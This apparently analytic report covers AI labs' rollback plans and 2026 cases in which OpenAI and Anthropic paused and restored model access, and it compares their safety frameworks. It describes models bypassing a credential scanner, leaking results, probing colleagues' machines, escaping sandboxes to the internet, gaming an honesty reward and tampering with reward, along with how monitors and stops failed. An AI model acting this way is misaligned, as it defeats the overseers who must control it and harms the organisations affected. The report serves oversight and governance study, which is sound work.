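Rehearsing the rollback plan while nothing is at stake can reveal a failure like that of OpenAI's automatic stop in September. Talking through the plan in a meeting is less useful because everyone will assume that the stop works and the snapshots open.

The company can rehearse a rollback on a copy of its systems. Someone plants a harmless fault in the copy, applies ten days of recorded changes on top of it, and asks the team to restore the earlier state and time each step. In a separate exercise, the company can plant a harmless fault in a real experiment branch without telling the reviewers and measure how long they take to notice it. This time is an estimate of *D*, but it is probably too low, since an agent that wanted to hide a fault might hide it better.

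The research team should rehearse the full rollback before Stage 2 opens and after any change of model or scaffold. Once a month, it can also restore one randomly chosen snapshot, which takes an hour or two and shows whether the files still open.

### A one-page plan for Stage 2

The security lead or the person on call can start this rollback without asking anyone. The company takes daily snapshots and keeps them for 90 days, along with the transcripts and input records. The older model and one from another supplier are ready for use at Stage 1. All deadlines run from the decision to roll back.

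| Deadline | Step | Who | Proof that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Stop the agents and every job they started; suspend their machines | Person on call | No jobs under the agents' accounts; their GPUs are idle |
| 30 minutes | Cancel the agents' credentials and end open sessions | Security lead | The old credentials fail |
| 1 hour | Copy logs and suspended machines to write-once storage | Security lead | Checksums match |
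| 4 hours | Choose the last snapshot before the fault and write down why | The Stage 2 approvers | All three have signed |
| 4 hours, if anything may have left the company | Telephone the organisations affected, even if the facts are incomplete | Training lead | A named person at each confirms |
| 12 hours | Take out every agent change since that snapshot; restore the data, settings and agents' notes from it | Engineer from another team | Checksums match, tests pass, and the old credentials still fail |
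| 24 hours | Find everything built on the withdrawn work and block its use | Training lead | A search finds none of it in use |
| 2 weeks | Review the withdrawn changes and readmit the good ones; rebuild blocked work in the order in which it arose | Reviewers, without the suspect model | Each item has a reviewer's name |

Until the approvers decide otherwise, people do the urgent work, with help from whichever fallback model does not share the fault. If the restoration takes more than 24 hours, in a rehearsal or a real rollback, the Stage 2 approval lapses because the claim it was based on is false.

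## Cases in which a developer withdrew and restored access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each withdrew access from some of their models and later restored part of it. Their accounts show what evidence they accepted for restoring access while their research was on hold. Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's long-running research model

The earliest case involves a long-running model that OpenAI let staff use in a limited, monitored way. This model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

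The model posted its results on GitHub against instructions and also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a credential scanner blocked it, the model bypassed the scanner. OpenAI reports that the model openly described this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. A monitor reading either could easily have detected this, so the case doesn't show how well the same monitor would do against a model that hides its aims.

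The GitHub post described a new way of lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had meant the result for its own Slack. The benchmark is a race to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record entries cite the post, taking the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model that another company was testing on the benchmark, also built on the post and credited it.

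OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model. The company wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, added the trajectory monitor and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It restored limited access after the small replay, in which the safeguards missed only actions that OpenAI judged low severity.

Two missed actions, besides the command to kill every process, make those ratings seem generous. In one, the model logged into other machines its user controlled and tried to log into colleagues' machines, with no good reason for either. It failed to get into the colleagues' machines, but a later attempt may succeed. In the other, the model started a second coding session with fewer restrictions than the job required.

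The replay is also limited evidence because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure. It shows that they catch much of what OpenAI already knew about. The company reports no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, but this is hard to interpret without the number of sessions. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, so staff now work with a somewhat different system from the one in the replay.

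In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the comparison with earlier models, which OpenAI describes as less persistent and unable to find a way out. He argues that something has gone badly wrong if a model is knowingly looking for a way out. This is a good argument for withdrawing access after a failed attempt, when the developer can still investigate without having to repair damage.

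OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day it told Hugging Face about the break-in. The evidence for restoring staff access did not apply to the evaluation the agents had escaped from. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in that evaluation.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

Before agents compromised OpenAI's research systems, frontier models on its research clusters could run code, and some could use tools that could reach the internet. On 20 July, after discovering the compromise, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It also paused all frontier-model work that used code or internet tools on the clusters, then began to restore that work one workload at a time, with a more limited way of running code.

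OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and had them red-teamed.

A second reason for restrictions arose during this work, when OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Astra then had to run in higher-security environments, and on 18 August many of its workloads were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which avoided some of the harm a pause can do to safety research.

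The restrictions on Astra reduced overall training very little. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%. A developer that withdraws one model therefore has to check what its researchers do with the spare computing power. If they give it to an older model with a different fault, the restriction may only shift the risk to that model.

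OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, 39 days after it shut down the container service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the restart by saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but does not report what the company learned from the smaller runs it had wanted to do first. It reports that Astra did well on several conduct tests, but the run was for future versions of Astra, and further training could change how they behave.

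On 18 August, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outsiders could hardly judge the new safeguards until OpenAI fully explained the attack. OpenAI published its technical report later that month, which made it easier to judge whether the safeguards addressed the right weaknesses, but not whether they worked.

On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

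### The breach of 20 September

The next failure came 23 days after the largest run restarted, when a research model reached an outside chatbot. The model had a search tool and could run code, but it was supposed to have access only to the offline web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the model got an answer to a trial question and then sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and in the other four it asked how to get further internet access.

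After the automatic stop failed, staff stopped the run by hand. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It would resume only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had red-teamed the system further.

OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the model's behaviour. The company therefore had no obvious grading fault to fix before continuing. Abandoning the model was expensive, but it meant OpenAI did not have to prove that more training would remove the behaviour.

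Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That dates the start of the pause to 20 September, so it began with the affected run, and other work stopped for at most 11 days.

OpenAI justified the restart by citing the red-teaming campaign in which its models attacked the rebuilt sandbox, the fixes that followed, and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one flaw the campaign found, in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so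 a company that installed every released update would still have had the flaw.

Live internet access stayed off for frontier training. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review it began after the July incident. A developer can evidently miss many incidents when they happen, so having no known new incidents on the day of a restart is weak evidence that none have occurred.

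### What the breach shows about the August evidence

OpenAI's August design was meant to keep an agent off the internet even if it took over one workload or service, but in September a single configuration error was enough to give an agent access. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, the kind of protection the August design should already have provided.

OpenAI had also red-teamed its research environments during the August pause. Either those tests missed the gap, or a later configuration change introduced it and the company needed to run the tests again. In both cases, the August results were not good evidence that the system was sealed on 20 September.

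One breach in 23 days could still be bad luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had been 90% confident that its controls would fail about once a year and had allowed a 10% chance that they would fail about once a month. The chance of at least one failure in 23 days is about 6% at the yearly rate and 54% at the monthly rate. After the breach, confidence in the yearly rate should fall from 90% to

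(0.9 × 0.06) / (0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.54) = 50%.

A single failure this soon is therefore a good reason to pause, even for a company that began with a lot of confidence.

OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, but monitors flagged the breach within minutes. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the breach as less severe than earlier incidents. But the failed stop shows that a safety case also has to cover what happens after an alert.

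The October restart had stronger support because OpenAI had deliberately tried to break the system and described some of what it found. But the evidence again came from the company itself, and a configuration can change after a red-teaming campaign just as it can after a two-week pause.

### Anthropic's paused tests and training

Before its pauses, Anthropic let outside organisations and its own staff test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards. It was also training unreleased models in reinforcement learning environments, which consist of tasks and the programs that score them. Two disclosures led it to withdraw some of this access. On 30 July, Anthropic reported the three intrusions during outside tests. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which AISI had let it access for the test.

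Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Before resuming the evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively looks for a way out or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed transcripts of recent internal tests, moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and set rules for outside testers. It built a similar classifier for training, but changed it to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

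By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

Anthropic restored access because it had better barriers and monitors, although it was still investigating why the models had acted as they did. Restoring access before fully explaining the failures is reasonable for a test in a sealed sandbox, but riskier for training, which can create or strengthen the fault.

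In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated, or could cheat, to get a high score. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep some environments closed until a person has reviewed them.

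Anthropic had already had to interrupt its training work twice that year. In February, it found that Mythos Preview was piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the environments. It could do this because it noticed the fault early. If it had noticed after 30 days, the same rollback would have discarded ten times as much training.

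In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated each only after fixing it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic thinks such flaws may have contributed to the incidents it later reported.

Anthropic was more confident in public in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The pause was probably already under way when it made the claim. Anthropic may have meant the guardrails on its public models, but a reader would not have guessed from the claim that any training was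 paused.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR, while OpenAI had already published one about its own incident. The fourth case of unauthorised internet access, which happened in January, went unnoticed throughout the pauses.

### Comparing the restarts

| | OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July–August |
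|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access before | Limited, monitored staff use | Running code and, in some cases, using internet tools on research clusters | Training with tools and a saved copy of the web | Cyber tests with reduced safeguards; training environments |
| Trigger | Evasion of limits during staff use | Hugging Face break-in; later, Astra's cyber capabilities | Contact with an outside chatbot | Intrusions during outside tests |
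| What stopped | Internal deployment | Code and internet tools; two weeks of some training; the largest planned run | The affected run, then training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments |
| Evidence for restoring access | Small replay of known failures | Workload reviews; new requirements in place | Red-teaming, followed by fixes | New classifiers, transcript review and stronger sandboxes |
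| Still restricted | Wider internal use | Some smaller runs | Live internet; training of the affected model | Some high-risk training environments |
| What happened next | No serious evasion in several weeks, by OpenAI's account | New breach 23 days after the largest run restarted | More than 100 organisations notified of agents' unauthorised activity by 23 October | Discovery of an older, fourth case |

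Each company restored access in parts, which limited the harm a mistaken decision could do. But none of these accounts mentions an outsider who had to approve the restart or gives a score that the safeguards or the model had to reach.

The company in the running example could set such a score before it restores Stage 2. Suppose one of its agents tried to contact a forbidden network after a job failed, and the company returned all the agents to Stage 1. When the company reruns the unchanged job, the agent makes the same attempt half the time. A single clean rerun after a fix would then prove very little, because even if the fix did nothing, one clean rerun would happen 50% of the time. Five in a row would happen only about 3% of the time.

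Those reruns test only one job, so the company should also have someone who did not work on the fix write new scenarios in which jobs fail for other reasons. If the agent passes, it can return to merging changes at 20 tasks a day with full review, while a person approves every cluster job. After 15 days and 300 tasks, the approvers can decide whether to go back to 60 tasks a day. If an agent tries to reach a forbidden network again during that time, the company should return the agents to Stage 1 and reconsider its explanation of the original failure before attempting another fix.

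## Judging developers' published plans

Outsiders had not seen a pass mark in advance for any of the restarts in 2026. To judge how a developer will handle its next decision, they have to start with its published plans. These are mainly frontier safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by the time GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

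### Six questions

Readers can put six questions to any plan for widening an agent's permissions:

1. Do permissions define the stages? The plan should list what an agent can read, change, run, spend and contact at each one.
2. Does the plan state the pass criteria beforehand? If the company sets them after seeing the results, it can choose criteria the agent has already met.
3. Can someone independent refuse? That person's job and pay shouldn't depend on the agent going ahead.
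4. Do the tripwires carry thresholds and deadlines? Without them, staff have to argue about whether to stop while the agent is still working.
5. Does the plan specify a rollback, and has the company rehearsed it?
6. Can outsiders verify any of this?

Whether a statement in a plan is a commitment or only an intention often depends on its verb. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches certain critical capabilities until the company has specified suitable safeguards. This is a commitment, because an outsider could say what would break it. OpenAI also writes that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reaches those capabilities, which is only an intention.

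The difference became important in August 2026. OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and the 2025 text did not yet contain a standard for safeguards at that level. To check whether the company kept its commitment, a reader would need to see the standard it used and the evidence that Astra's higher-security environments met it.

A company can also rewrite its own commitments. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons among the changes since the previous risk report. Updating a threshold is reasonable when the company has learned something, but readers should check whether the company moved it just before a model would have crossed it.

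### Capability thresholds and permission stages

Both companies build their frameworks mainly around capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model could do, while a permission stage describes what the company lets it do. In the running example, one team could use a model at Stage 0 while another used the same model at Stage 3, where it could do far more damage with the same capabilities.

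OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had been given a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be if, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

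The framework requires stronger security controls at the High level. At Critical, development must halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards. Between those two levels, an agent could go from proposing changes to merging them, and from ten tasks a day to thousands, without crossing a threshold. A developer that followed the framework perfectly would still need separate rules for those steps.

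The framework includes permissions as a possible safeguard. OpenAI can argue that a model above a threshold won't cause severe harm because it lacks the access it would need. But that argument holds only while access stays narrow, so it should come with a list of permissions and a rule for changing them.

Anthropic comes closer to defining a stage. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have some capacity for autonomous work and deception. Anthropic expects systems to meet it first inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their successors' safety. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an agent more access, even if the model stayed the same. But Anthropic doesn't define "extensive", so two managers could disagree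 about whether permission to merge code counts.

Its threshold for automated AI research is more precise, and a company can reach it in two ways. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly include automation, in a way likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and doubling the speed would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

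Anthropic sets its threshold for the speed of progress at twice the normal rate and OpenAI sets its at five times, though the two companies measure progress differently. Anthropic's consequences for crossing the threshold are milder. It plans ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and published reports, while OpenAI commits to halting. Judging which plan is stricter therefore requires comparing both the thresholds and the consequences.

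Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is getting close to its threshold. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This estimate is not conclusive, because the threshold concerns overall capabilities and uses a baseline from before AI contributed much to the research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but it is uncertain whether this was the part about automated research.

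### Where the frameworks cover internal use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI can do. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capabilities. The entry for High self-improvement has no such requirement, although a model at that level is the most obvious candidate for research work. However, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model with any High capability can also carry out long attacks without human direction.

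The framework also covers only very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the 2026 incidents described earlier came close to this. An agent could ruin a month of experiments or break into another company's systems without doing severe harm by this definition. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover smaller harms, so a reader has to look for permission rules in its posts about sandboxes and monitoring.

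OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But OpenAI applies its processes to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This would cover an agent that disables its monitor, but it may not cover one that corrupts a shared dataset by mistake while following instructions.

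Anthropic plans to report on the capabilities, behaviour and monitoring of AI systems that have extensive access. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument might rely on dividing up access, reviewing code and restricting internal use. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

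Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section on a review before internal deployment and a detailed appendix on monitoring internal use. Two of the eight claims in its main argument are that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is thus much more confident that its models don't have this fault than that its safeguards would mitigate the harm if they did. A company deciding whether to let an agent merge code would want stronger evidence about the safeguards.

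### What outsiders can check

A published goal is easier to check when it has a date and a measure. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of getting better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. It aimed to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could find everything found by the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, outsiders who are paid for the jailbreaks they discover. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal and reached it on 6 October.

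Outsiders can check the date and read how Anthropic made the comparison, but Anthropic did the judging itself. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments", so missing one would be embarrassing but would not breach the policy. A useful goal for research agents would be for an automatic stop to work in 20 out of 20 rehearsals by a set date, with an outside observer present.

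Anthropic also lets outsiders review some of its risk reports. Its plan calls for at least one expert, disinterested reviewer once the company reaches the threshold for automated research. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from management, has been able to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history. This gives the trustees some influence over who examines the evidence, but that is much weaker than a right to refuse a deployment. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which can't count as independent when the report is about Claude models.

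Mowshowitz, in thezvi, finds such reports valuable because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies. He worries that a company could easily write one that meets the requirements but reveals little, if it wanted to. An outside reviewer therefore needs to be able to ask for evidence the company left out.

The table applies the six questions to what the two companies have published, including the posts and incident reports discussed earlier. "None found" refers only to published material, since a company may have private internal rules. "Not checked" implies nothing about a company's plans.

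| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do permissions define the stages? | Partly: three broad stages, but none found for steps such as merging code | Partly: one threshold depends on "extensive access", which it doesn't define | Not checked |
| Are there pass criteria beforehand? | Capability levels in words; no pass marks found for safeguards | Numbers for automated research; none found for the alignment and security of its next model | Not checked |
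| Can someone independent refuse? | Senior managers can veto training runs; no outside veto found | Trustees can request outside review; no outside veto found | Not checked |
| Do tripwires carry thresholds and deadlines? | Deadlines for some alerts; no rate of misbehaviour found at which a run must stop | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; no thresholds or deadlines found | Not checked |
| Is there a rehearsed rollback? | A stop within 35 seconds; no rehearsal of a full rollback found | A training run returned to a checkpoint; no general plan or rehearsal found | Not checked |
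| Can outsiders verify it? | Partly: four assessors with limited access | Partly: risk reports, outside reviewers and some access for METR | Not checked |

### When a competitor goes ahead

If one developer holds back, a less careful competitor may build the same thing anyway. Both frameworks allow for this. OpenAI sets a requirement and states when it may relax it, while Anthropic starts with a more modest plan and commits to doing more if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

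Under its framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards in an area if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and publish information to support that claim.

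Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. The company now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If it paused alone, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

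An example with invented figures shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a careful company's systems have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a reckless rival's have a 10% chance. If the careful company pauses, the total risk is 10%. If it continues, and its safety research halves the rival's risk, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, which is slightly better than pausing. But if the research only cuts the rival's risk to 8%, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6%, and pausing would have been safer. The argument depends on how much the careful company improves its rivals' behaviour, which is hard to measure and easy for the company to overestimate.

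The case for relaxing safeguards also depends on the kind of harm. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company that refuses them prevents little. But a rival's reckless agents don't make a company's own research agent any less likely to sabotage its training system. If the company lets its own risk rise from 1% to 5% because the rival's is 10%, the total risk rises from 10.9% to 14.5%. That increase of 3.6 percentage points is almost as large as the 4-point increase there would be without the rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most uses of the clause for research agents, if the company applies it honestly.

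GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's wording, because readers would be worse off if they relied on a promise that would fail under pressure. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports and roadmaps.

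OpenAI's clause is also hard to apply, because the company can use it only after confirming what safeguards a rival has. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Without that knowledge, OpenAI would have to guess at a rival's safeguards, which the clause doesn't allow.

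### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its competitors. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the announcement from Amodei's essay of 30 November. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

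The company used the time mainly for security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began assessing major new algorithms before using them in training, to see whether they would make models harder to monitor.

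In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. Anthropic could still make progress during the delay because its other research continued. The delay may be more useful for the security work than for postponing those capabilities.

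Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. In October, the company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risks it disclosed to investors before its stock market listing. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The filing is better evidence than an essay, but it concerns the delay rather than the safety work.

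Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This condition resembles a gate, except that Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. If the company published the security tests that its new clusters have to pass, and an outside assessor confirmed the results, readers could tell whether the delay ended because the clusters had passed or because the time had run out.

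The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This delay matters more directly for research agents than the pretraining delay because it limits what staff can do with an existing model. It also shows that a developer can restrict internal use before any law requires it.

### What the law requires inside the company

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 imposes the clearest legal duty on internal use in the United States. The largest developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and they must follow it. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. A developer could meet these requirements without permission stages, independent vetoes or a rehearsed rollback.

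Because a published framework becomes binding, a company has a reason to word it cautiously. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. Mowshowitz complains in thezvi that this amounts to one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Whether California could enforce a promise may therefore depend on which document it appears in.

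New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which was not yet in force in July.

The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that companies place on the European market, so it is much less clear that they apply to a model used only by a developer's own staff. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has the same limited coverage of internal models.

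Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules set a maximum number of agents, a minimum share of work for people to review, or a test that an agent must pass before it can merge code, so developers decide these things for themselves.

### The proposals of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development.

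Two parts of the proposal would directly affect internal use. Companies would have to assess risks, including those from alignment, monitoring and security, each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could also block training or internal deployment, through a defined administrative process, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Neither company's published plans give an independent body the power to refuse. The assessment would be required for each new model but not for each new permission, so an agent could pass it with read-only access and gain merge rights a month later without another assessment.

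Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably. To control the pace, Amodei suggests blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap would also slow harmless work.

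The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve others. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if it continued throughout. Tech Trenches points out that safety and security work is exempt, and that Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A project to make training more reliable, for example, could improve both safety and capabilities.

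Both of these critics of the delay consider Amodei's measures too weak. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and an international agreement, because he doubts that anyone will learn to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. The Tech Trenches blogger objects mainly to Anthropic checking its own promises. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

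Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day. They want proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold and limits on how far AI can surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and call on every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

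To set the thresholds, they suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. Companies would have to agree on the test text and how to split it into pieces for their numbers to be comparable.

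OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them. The figures would help outsiders follow how capable its models are becoming, but they are a poor guide to what an agent should be permitted to do. Two agents built on the same base model start from the same perplexity, but later training can make one evade limits that the other respects. Perplexity also doesn't show whether an agent works in a sandbox or has access to a training cluster.

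Monitorability, their main criterion for the first threshold, is much more relevant to a research agent. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and writes that "the details will matter a lot". One important detail is the score a model must reach. A shared standard would also have to specify in advance whether better alignment can make up for lower monitorability, as OpenAI argued it can when it released GPT-6 Astra.
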